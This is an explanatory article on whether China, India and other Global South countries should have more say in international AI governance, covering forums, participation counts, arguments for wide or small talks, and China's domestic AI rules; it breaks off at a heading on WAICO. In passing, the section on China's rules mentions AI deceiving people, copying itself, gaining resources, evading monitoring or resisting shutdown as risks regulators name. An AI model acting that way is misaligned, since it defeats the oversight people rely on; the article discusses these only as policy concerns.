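# Including China, India and other countries in the global debate on AI risk and regulation

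## Who takes part in international talks on AI

International talks on artificial intelligence (AI) are the meetings, declarations and standing bodies through which governments try to agree on how AI may affect their societies and which rules its makers should follow. Governments adopted their first joint AI standard in May 2019, and the first AI forum to include every member state of the United Nations (UN) met in July 2026. Between those dates, a fairly small group of countries did most of the talking. Governments and researchers now disagree about whether China, India and the many states that joined late or not at all should have more say over the agenda and the rules.

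### Where developers build frontier AI

The disagreement starts from an imbalance in who makes the technology. Training and running frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes a great deal of compute (chips and data centres). In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

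The estimate counts clusters by location, so one that an American company runs in the Gulf counts toward the Gulf. It also includes only clusters that outsiders know about, so it understates the computing capacity of a country that builds clusters without disclosing them. Neither limitation seems large enough to change the ranking.

Counting models instead of machines narrows the gap between the top two. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35, and those everywhere else 13. That gives China about a third of the total, roughly double its share of compute. ("Notable" is a looser test than "frontier", though the same report finds that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.)

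A forum without China lacks the only country besides the United States that builds frontier models in quantity. Excluding India leaves out a very large population of users and a government that must deal with systems built mostly abroad. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, so even American and Chinese officials are negotiating over technology that their governments mostly do not build.

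Open-weight models give countries with little compute a partial way around the problem, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. The United Nations panel notes that sensitive data can then stay in the country and that the producer cannot cut off access. This appeals to governments that want AI sovereignty, the ability to decide how AI is built and used on their own territory. However, the producer can no longer see misuse or step in to stop it.

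### The main forums

The first forums were small and open only to selected states. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. According to the OECD, leaders of the G20, which includes China and India, endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in 2020 with India among its fifteen founders and merged its work with the OECD's in 2024. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a new GPAI member must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show a record of promoting responsible AI, supply competent experts and pay €20,000 a year. Every existing member must also agree to the new member joining.

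The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI. Other governments can support it by joining a Friends Group, which had 57 countries and one region by October 2025, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Membership requires little of them. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) reports that the group had 66 members in March 2026, 34 of which attended that month's meeting in Tokyo.

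A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government (2023) described the participants, who included the United States and China, as "leading AI nations". Summits in Seoul and Paris followed. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes that the fourth, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South, a loose label for Africa, Latin America, and developing Asia and the Pacific. In a 2026 policy brief for the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries run together, Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish count delegations from more than a hundred countries and international organisations at the New Delhi summit.

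AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, have had a network since 2024. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, AISI, calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The UN joined these talks late. In August 2025, the General Assembly passed a resolution setting the terms for two bodies. The UN Scientific Panel, which supplied the compute figures above, assesses evidence and makes no policy recommendations. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all member states. It was first held in Geneva in July 2026, and a second session is scheduled for New York in May 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026)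 reports that the Dialogue's present mandate does not extend beyond that session.

The week after the Geneva session, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported in November that WAICO had grown to 38 founding members and that China was the first to approve the agreement.

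| Forum | Start | Who belongs or took part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles and GPAI | 2019 and 2020 | GPAI: 46 countries and the EU, including India, Brazil, Senegal and Saudi Arabia, but not China | OECD |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | 2023 | The G7, with 66 members in the Friends Group | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications |
| Bletchley summit | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU signed, including the United States and China | UK government |
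| Seoul and Paris summits | 2024 and 2025 | Guests of the host governments | South Centre |
| New Delhi summit | February 2026 | 92 countries had signed its declaration by March 2026 | South Centre |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the United States and the EU | AISI |
| UN Scientific Panel | First met March 2026 | 40 experts in a personal capacity: two from the United States, two from China, one from India | United Nations |
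| Global Dialogue | July 2026 | All 193 UN member states | Tanner and colleagues |
| WAICO | July 2026 | 38 founding members, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan | EconoTimes, Xinhua |

Even a list of all 193 UN members leaves out Taiwan, which matters for AI because it is home to TSMC, the company that dominates the manufacture of leading-edge chips.

### The count of 118 countries

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts formed in October 2023, checked which countries were party to each of seven initiatives. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024), found that Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven, while 118 of the UN's 193 members belonged to none. Much of the case that the talks exclude people rests on that count of 118.

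The missing countries included 48 of 54 in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. They also included one of the 23 states in the UN's Eastern European group, but no Western European country.

The result depends a good deal on the sample:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- a GPAI ministerial declaration (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
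- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

The Advisory Body counted only initiatives that spanned regions and were outside the UN. This excluded regional efforts, such as those of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, as well as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The Body did not count a country as a participant merely because the European Union or the African Union had taken part.

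Only G7 members can be party to a G7 ministers' statement, so no other country could have belonged to all seven initiatives. The finding that seven countries did is therefore close to a restatement of who is in the G7. The count of 118 countries that belonged to none is more reliable, because a country needed to belong to only one initiative to stay out of that group. But the G20 principles alone kept China and India out of it, so the count does not measure whatever is wrong with their place in the talks.

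It is also out of date. The sample ends with Seoul, at which point 75 countries had joined at least one initiative. By March 2026 the New Delhi Declaration had 92 signatory countries in the South Centre brief. If all of those are UN members, at least 17 of the 118 have since signed something that would pass the Advisory Body's own test, and WAICO's founders probably add a few more. Yet the United Nations panel's 2026 report, relying on the UN's trade and development body, still puts it in the present tense: 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". That was a fair summary of mid-2024. (By coincidence, about 118 countries also took part in the New Delhi summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The two figures have nothing to do with each other.)

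### Why "Global South" misleads

"Global South" describes the countries missing in 2024 fairly accurately, since 117 of the 118 came from the UN's African, Asia-Pacific, and Latin American and Caribbean groups. Some organisations prefer "Global Majority", which covers much the same countries. Either term is misleading if it suggests a bloc with a common position.

India joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on secure supply chains for chips and AI, on 20 February 2026, on the sidelines of its own summit, according to Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026). Five months later, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos were founding members of WAICO, China's organisation. Kazakhstan joined both, Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Brazil is a member of GPAI and also a founder of WAICO, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to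 establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico belong to the OECD itself.

Countries differ in wealth as much as in political alignment. Saudi Arabia can afford data centres on a scale that Laos cannot. China, which often presents itself as a developing country, has more AI computing power than any country except the United States.

### Four meanings of inclusion

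People who call for "inclusion" can mean at least four things: being invited to the talks, having a chance to speak, helping to draft the text, or having the power to reject the result or carry it out. A country can easily have one of these without the next one on the list.

It is easier to invite a country to talks on AI than to give it a part in the discussions or the decisions. The United Nations writes on its page about the Global Dialogue that "every country has a seat at the table of AI", which is accurate in the sense that every country is invited. When the G7 met at Évian in June 2026, France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout the discussions, according to Tanner and colleagues. It also gave executives from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic a working lunch with the leaders. However, the summit's nine declarations were the G7 leaders' own.

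Drafting happens before a summit, mostly out of public view. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft of the New Delhi text that officials passed to the EU's member governments while the number of participating countries was still blank. A government that sees a text at that stage can ask for changes, while one that first sees it on the day can only sign or stay away. Of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives, only the Council of Europe entry records who was in a drafting group. The other six record endorsement, so most of the Body's well-known count does not show who wrote the texts.

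States have both formal and practical power over the result. Formal power depends on the voting rule. Any GPAI member can block a new applicant, but in the General Assembly, two votes against the members of the Scientific Panel in February 2026 could not stop 117 states from approving them. Practical power depends on the resources a state controls. If the United States declined to apply a rule on training frontier models, the rule would not cover three quarters of the computing power in the largest known clusters, regardless of the vote. Most states have no such power, and many could not enforce a rule they supported. The United Nations panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

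India and China, the two largest countries outside the older groups, differ quite a lot on these four tests. India helped found GPAI, hosted a summit and was a guest at Évian, but it is not a member of the network of safety institutes. China attended the Bletchley summit and now has its own organisation, but it belongs to neither GPAI nor the network.

### What is in dispute

Participants disagree partly about which dangers the talks should address. Some put catastrophic risk first, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse, including loss of human control over AI. Others focus on harms already under way, or on the danger of being left behind, and ask for capacity-building, which means help with the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions a country needs to develop, use and regulate AI. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments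 were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. It is not clear that rich and poor countries divide along these lines.

People disagree about whether including more countries in the talks would make anyone safer. The United Nations Advisory Body argued that rules must be global to work, and that red lines would be enforceable only with worldwide support. It also conceded that limiting participation made sense early on, and that the most advanced systems, arguably the ones most in need of control, keep getting more expensive to build. The rising expense supports the case for smaller talks, because if only a few countries can build these systems, only those countries may need to negotiate. However, the two leading countries, the United States and China, are rivals, and people differ on whether they can discuss safety at all while they compete,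 either officially or through unofficial (Track II) dialogue between experts and former officials who do not negotiate for their governments.

It is disputed whether some countries stay silent in international talks because they lack money and trained staff or because the hosts settle the agenda before other delegations arrive. The two problems need different remedies. It is also unclear how much a long list of signatories matters. The New Delhi Declaration has more than three times as many signatory countries as the Bletchley Declaration, but neither is binding.

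## The arguments for a wide debate and for a small one

Advocates of wider talks usually give several reasons at once, which makes their case hard to test. One is the moral claim that people affected by a technology should have a say in its rules. Three others are predictions that absent countries know of harms others miss, that rules fail if developers or users they don't cover ignore them, and that excluded states build rival bodies. Any of these four could be wrong while the rest hold, and they do not all support the same kind of participation.

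### A say for the people affected

An AI system released in one country can mislead voters or displace workers in any other. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post written for the research group GovAI shortly before the Bletchley summit, Adan concludes that it is unethical for the countries that host developers to design the rules alone. According to theglobal.blog's *The politics of inevitability* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres also said in Shanghai in July 2026 that all of humanity should shape a technology with such reach, not a handful of countries or companies.

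Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that countries which build little AI of their own depend on decisions made elsewhere about both the technology and its regulation. These countries have to use models trained mostly on other people's data. They also come under pressure to adopt foreign rules, because European Union standards tend to spread abroad (the "Brussels Effect").

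Few people reject the premise outright, but it does not settle how much say each country should have, or in what form. A defender of small talks can accept it and still argue that affected people most need protection, which a fair process does not give them if it never produces a rule. The essay on theglobal.blog, though sympathetic to Guterres, makes the related point that repeating a principle at one forum after another does not give the UN the capacity to govern.

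### Knowledge of harms that others miss

Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, argues that the people who suffer a harm are the ones who understand what a remedy has to do. Officials and executives in North America, Western Europe and China define most AI harms from a distance, so they overlook some, such as companies testing products where legal protection is weak. Png wants people from the Global South to interpret risks, challenge forums that exclude them and propose other ways of governing.

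Experience with earlier technologies makes this somewhat plausible. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by Podar, Baffour and other young advocates from the group Encode, cites the Kenyan mobile-money service M-PESA. The service lifted 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2% of Kenyan households, but also exposed users to opaque pricing and new kinds of fraud. Policymakers in the region had to respond to problems that those in richer countries had barely faced.

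A small forum could still learn from the countries it leaves out by commissioning research or hiring experts from them. Png answers that organisers often consult people and then change nothing, a pattern known as the "paradox of participation", so the people consulted need power over the agenda as well as a hearing.

Governments may not have the knowledge that a wider debate is meant to bring in. When Kenya's government introduced a digital identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took it to court over privacy and discrimination. A Kenyan government delegation would have represented the defendant in that case. The need for this knowledge is therefore a better reason to include researchers, workers and civil society groups than to add government delegations.

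### Rules that outsiders can ignore

A rule on AI protects people only to the extent that it covers those who could cause the harm. Adan expects that group to grow because AI development is getting cheaper and technical knowledge is spreading. For some dangers, a gap in one country's rules is enough to expose every country, for example if that country lets someone publish a tool that helps design biological weapons.

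Companies can also move to wherever the rules are weakest. Podar and colleagues compare this with the 1980s and 1990s, when firms in rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones with weaker laws, until governments agreed on the Basel Convention to control the trade. They also cite the contaminated Chinese infant formula of 2008, which affected more than 300,000 children and led 24 countries to impose bans. Those countries could protect themselves at the border without any global rule, so the case supports the argument less than it seems to. Nobody can stop an open-weight model at a border in the same way, so the comparison understates the problem for AI.

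Outsiders can weaken a safety rule even if they never cause an accident. If the rule is expensive to follow, developers who obey it may fall behind those who do not, which gives the obedient developers' governments a reason to relax it. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, warn that without cooperation, competition between states or companies may lead them to invest too little in safety.

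The most detailed version of this argument comes from people who want to halt the race altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must cover all countries.

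Scher and colleagues want their draft treaty to cover many countries, because they accept that rules fail if outsiders ignore them, but they would let only a few write it. The treaty gives control to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and limits how many parties must agree to change the terms. Other states would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under threat of sanctions.

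The argument for wide authorship also assumes that states comply better with rules they helped to write. Adan supports this with two failed treaties led by major economies, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which bred mistrust among the countries left out. These treaties are not very good evidence, because insiders opposed them too. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

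*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) uses a stronger example, nuclear weapons. It argues that inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, including places their own governments distrust, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied to rivals as well as friends. But the treaty's history supports both a small debate and a wide one. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the first text and submitted it as identical drafts to a committee of eighteen nations in 1967. States without nuclear weapons then won changes, including a commitment to pursue disarmament, and most of the world joined later.

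### Rival bodies

Adan warned in 2023 that if Western countries left the Global South out, China would fill the gap, and pointed to a new AI study group in BRICS, the bloc that then consisted of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Sengupta (2026) reports in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* that BRICS leaders signed their own declaration on the global governance of AI in 2025. WAICO followed a year later.

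The prediction has held up better than the explanation. China attended the Bletchley summit before it proposed WAICO, and Brazil was a member of GPAI when it helped to found WAICO. A place in one forum does not stop a government from building another, although a government that is invited but has little control over the agenda may still feel excluded.

Powerful states also leave forums that they find too wide. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that the United States led most of the successful moves of negotiations from one international body to another. On intellectual property, rich countries moved the talks from the UN's trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing states. Widening a forum to keep some governments involved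 may therefore lead others to leave.

It is also unclear whether rival bodies do much harm. They can issue conflicting rules, and small delegations cannot attend them all. But Cihon and colleagues note that many separate trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, though it took decades. The existence of WAICO is better evidence that China wanted its own forum than that earlier forums should have included more countries, which it supports only weakly.

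### The case for a small group

The strongest argument for limiting talks to a few states is that few can build frontier AI or stop others from building it. Leicht writes in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that most agreements would be a farce without the United States. American and Chinese companies also operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to a finding by the UN's telecommunications agency cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). More than 150 countries have no such data centres.

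If a handful of governments can deal with most of the immediate danger, it seems reckless to make them wait for everyone else. Their agreement can also spread to other countries later. Adan, who favours inclusion, cites the global minimum corporate tax, which began in the OECD and the G20 and grew to include more than 130 countries. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the AI commitments of the G7 and the OECD as similarly open.

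Large forums are also slow, because each pair of parties may have a disagreement to settle. Ten parties make 45 pairs, and the 193 members of the UN make 18,528. In practice there are fewer disagreements to settle, because states negotiate in blocs and many have no quarrel with each other.

Trade talks suggest how far the formula overstates the delay. In 1947, according to Cihon and colleagues, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a cut of 38%. The number of pairs rose about 45-fold, from 171 to 7,750, while the time rose about 11-fold. That is still a long wait for a technology that changes every few months, but the larger group did agree on the deeper cut. (The Global Dialogue avoids the problem in another way, since its mandate does not include negotiating a treaty.)

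A related worry is that forums with many members produce weak agreements. Cihon and colleagues call this a trade-off between breadth and depth, and conclude that a central AI institution will probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth". Their main example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators removed most of its legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. But the pressure to weaken that agreement came from one very powerful state, which any serious small group on AI would also have to include.

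There is also reason to expect new members to weaken regulation. Chatham House, a London think tank, finds that many countries in the Global South put access to AI infrastructure, data and compute ahead of regulation, and that middle powers have become less keen on strict rules because they fear losing access to the technology. But it describes the same retreat in the United Kingdom, whose government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment, so a small group of rich countries could have the same problem.

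The last objection is that governments using AI to monitor and repress their citizens could present a seat in a global forum, or a signature on a set of principles, as proof that their practices are acceptable. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to this view in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would have to reject AI-powered repression. They would share chips, deny them to adversaries, and gradually admit other countries that met their standards. Amodei has a commercial interest in the chip restrictions, which would hold back his company's Chinese competitors, but the concern does not depend on his motives.

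The legitimacy a government gains from a seat probably depends on the subject. Talks about testing models for dangerous capabilities would give it little cover for tracking dissidents, whereas a declaration on "responsible" public uses of AI might give it much more. Surveillance also doesn't neatly separate democracies from other governments. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite research showing that parts of China's social credit system, including blacklists and widespread surveillance, already exist in countries such as the United States. Amodei himself asks the US government to stop its agencies from buying personal data in bulk.

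These arguments for small talks support different groups. Talks meant to bring together those who can build or stop frontier AI would have to include China, but Amodei's standards would exclude it if the aim were to deny legitimacy to governments that use AI for repression. Ryan, replying to Amodei, objects that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favours a group of middle powers that pool complementary strengths to gain influence.

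Talks among a few countries can also fail, even if only the United States and China take part. Leicht argues that no large AI power has much incentive to propose a deal that the others could accept. He concludes that people working on international AI governance should mostly prepare for how countries will react once transformative AI is in use.

### An accident calculation with invented numbers

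The argument that rules fail if outsiders ignore them is partly arithmetic, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose there are ten developers, each in a different country, and each has a 2% chance per year of causing a severe accident. A strict safety rule would cut that to 0.5%. Suppose also that an accident at one developer makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely.

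The chance of no accident is then the product of each developer's chance of avoiding one. If the rule binds six of the ten, the product is 0.995⁶ × 0.98⁴, or about 0.895, so the total risk is about 10.5%. If it binds all ten, the total risk falls to 4.9%.

| Developers bound | Yearly risk for each bound developer | Yearly chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.3% |
| Six | 0.5% | 10.5% |
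| Ten | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Ten, under a weaker rule | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| Ten, under a much weaker rule | 1.5% | 14.0% |

The last two rows show what happens if the only way to bring in the remaining four is to weaken the rule for everybody. The wide rule still does better than the narrow one as long as each developer's risk stays below about 1.1%. The strict rule removes three quarters of each developer's risk, while a wide rule needs to remove only about 45% of it to do better. A wide agreement can therefore include a fair amount of compromise, but one that changes little would do worse than the narrow rule.

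Unequal risks leave less room for a wide rule to be weaker than a strict one. If the six leading developers each run a 2.8% risk and the other four each run 0.8%, the average is still 2%. If the strict rule again removes three quarters of the risk but binds only the leading six, the total risk is about 7.2%. A wide rule would have to remove about 63% of each developer's risk to beat that. The case for a strict deal among the leaders gets stronger as their share of the risk grows.

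The assumption most likely to be wrong is that accidents at different developers are independent. Developers copy each other's methods and sometimes build on each other's models, so one hidden flaw could cause several accidents at once. In the extreme case, the safer developers have accidents only in years when the riskier ones do, and the total risk equals that of the riskiest developer. A rule binding six of the ten developers would then leave the total risk at 2%, the same as with no rule, while a rule binding all ten would cut it to 0.5%. Shared flaws therefore strengthen the case for covering every developer.

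Delay also matters. Suppose, with the original numbers, that six developers could accept the strict rule today, while a deal for all ten would take two years, with no rule in the meantime. The wide deal would take until the end of the fifth year to make up for the extra risk in the first two. Binding the six now and the other four in two years would be better than either option, if the early deal did not discourage those four from joining.

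The calculation supports including every state that hosts a dangerous developer, whether rich or poor, ally or rival, but it gives no reason to include a country without one. Adding the other 183 members of the UN would leave the figures in the table unchanged, or make them worse if those countries slowed the talks or weakened the rule. The case for including them has to be made on other grounds. Their people live with the results, they may know of harms that the developers' governments miss, and they may turn to rival bodies if they are left out.

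The example counts only accidents by developers, so it omits misuse by someone who downloads an open-weight model in a country that develops no frontier models. Enforcing a rule against such misuse would require that country's police and courts. States without frontier developers may also have more influence than the example allows. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that countries such as India and Singapore could make a real difference in controlling catastrophic risk from AI. It bases this on how companies build and use advanced models, and on these countries' long-standing role in multilateral institutions.

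### Matching the forum to the question

Since the arguments point to different groups, many researchers hold that different questions need different forums. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, start from the observation that international cooperation is complex and costly, and that not every AI issue needs it. Dennis and colleagues examine nine policy areas and ask four questions about each:

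- Does one country's choice harm or help people in others?
- Can companies escape a rule by moving?
- Do some governments lack the capacity to regulate on their own?
- Do national systems need to work together?

They find strong benefits from international action on compute providers, for example. The questions also help in choosing the forum's members. If the problem is that companies can move, the forum needs the countries they might move to. If the problem is a lack of capacity, the forum needs the governments that lack it, even those that host no developer.

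ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues had made a similar distinction in 2020. They think international agreement matters most for military AI that could escalate a conflict, and for systems built in one region and used in another. Separate regional standards may be better in areas such as healthcare, where societies weigh the trade-offs differently. They add that governments can accept the same practical rule for different moral reasons, so a forum can admit states with different values. Some philosophers object that rules agreed in this way may have too little substance. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule is stronger if several traditions support it.

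*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) divides AI governance among four institutions. National law would govern the training of frontier models, and an international agency would evaluate models and check compliance with safeguards. A treaty would limit the spread of the most advanced chips. A US-led partnership of allies would develop frontier AI and, in its last phase, make agreements with adversaries. A government could join some of these and not others. Cihon and colleagues similarly suggest that states could split a comprehensive treaty on military AI into parts on testing, liability and limits on use, so that the major powers could ratify at least a few.

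This middle view fits the arguments better than a general preference for large or small talks. A crisis line between the United States and China does not need 193 members, and a capacity-building programme makes little sense without the countries that lack capacity. But someone has to decide which question goes to which forum, and powerful states are best placed to move a subject to a body they control. They can also afford to send delegates to every meeting, while a poorer government may have to choose which to attend. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept part of this difficulty when they say that working out which issues need global agreement is itself a task for people from many cultures.

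## China's position

China's government supports a wide debate. It argues that every state has an equal right to develop AI, that the UN should be the main channel for governing it, and that a few rich countries should not settle the rules among themselves. It also insists that people must keep control of the technology. It regulates AI at home more closely than most governments do, though its binding rules mainly concern the content that AI services produce.

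### Beijing's case from 2023 to 2026

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Under the initiative, all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups, which Chinese officials often call "small clubs", to hold other countries back. It also calls for AI to remain under human control and for UN talks on an international AI body. The initiative accuses no country by name, but the United States had begun restricting sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier.

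*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, identifies two principles that laid the groundwork for WAICO: respect for national sovereignty in how countries deploy AI, and AI as a "global public good". Chinese officials use the second phrase to mean that poorer countries should share in AI's benefits. Economists use it more strictly, for things that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use does not deplete. An open-weight model comes close to meeting both conditions, but a model available only through a paid service does not meet the first.

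In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and released a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan's stated principles include safety, controllability, sovereignty, development and open cooperation. Xi Jinping raised the WAICO proposal that November at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), Xi hoped the organization would help countries cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

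In June 2026 the Chinese government released a white paper on global governance as a whole, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. Its title reflects the broader claim behind China's AI proposals, that the present international order is unfair to developing countries.

Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference a month later devoted more attention to the dangers of AI. He called for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation quoted by MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies the speech as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January, but in reference to future technologies in general.

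Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how far China's proposals differ from other countries'. They scored fifteen AI governance bodies and texts on how much weight each gives to several principles, from 0 to 1, and combined the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The score can range from −2 to +3. WAICO's proposed design scored +2, China's 2023 initiative +1.5, the UN's new AI bodies 0, the Bletchley summit −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. The African Union's AI strategy also scored +1.5, so China is not alone in putting development first. WAICO differed from the others by combining that emphasis with membership open to any state.

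Under this formula, giving more weight to safety always lowers the score. A text that gave full weight to all five principles would get +1, the same as one that stressed only development. The scores therefore describe the balance of China's proposals and cannot show whether Beijing neglects safety.

### What a company must do at home

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to any company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. The company is responsible for the content its service generates. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. For a company launching its own model, this works much like a licence,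 because it must complete the registration before opening the service to the public.

A technical document published in February 2024 put numbers on the assessment. It came from TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. Companies had to:

- reject a source of training data if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful
- build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled
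- show that the model refused at least 95% of the questions it should refuse
- show that it refused no more than 5% of a separate set of questions it should answer

The last requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

The document listed 31 risks, starting with political content under the heading "core socialist values". The others included discrimination, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine. The document also told companies to pay attention to the risk of AI deceiving people, copying itself or helping someone make a biological weapon, but it set no test for these.

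Labelling rules followed in September 2025. Providers must put a visible label on AI-generated content where it could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms have to look for the hidden label and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes a new provision on AI. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, the provision is mainly a policy signal and creates no new binding duties for developers. The newsletter describes it as part of a wider pattern of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

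These rules control content much more than they test technical safety. The two overlap a little, since a company that learns to make its model refuse political questions can use similar methods for questions about weapons. But checking a chatbot's answers is a poor test of whether an AI agent would evade monitoring or resist being shut down. The interim measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so registration would come too late if a developer lost control of a model before release.

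### The voluntary framework on loss of control

China addresses technical safety mostly through the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has updated every year since 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that version 2.0 was not binding but might preview future standards and possibly regulations. The CAC guided the work, so the framework gives some idea of what the regulator takes seriously.

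Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, treated loss of control as a danger in its own right, including the possibility that AI could gain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that publishing such a document each year let the regulator keep its influence without issuing more binding law.

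TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026, according to TMTPost's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Its preface warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively, and that its speed and direction could exceed what people can foresee or control. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles. The English version includes a fourteen-page annex on managing the risks of AI agents.

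The same document calls innovation the "first priority" and makes preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance. It is unclear what a company should do when the two conflict.

Other signs of change in 2026 are less definite. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, and in October that experts had drafted AI laws. Neither is a binding rule on frontier models. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the laws that China's legislature passed on 6 November, and a general AI law is not among them.

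### What WAICO is

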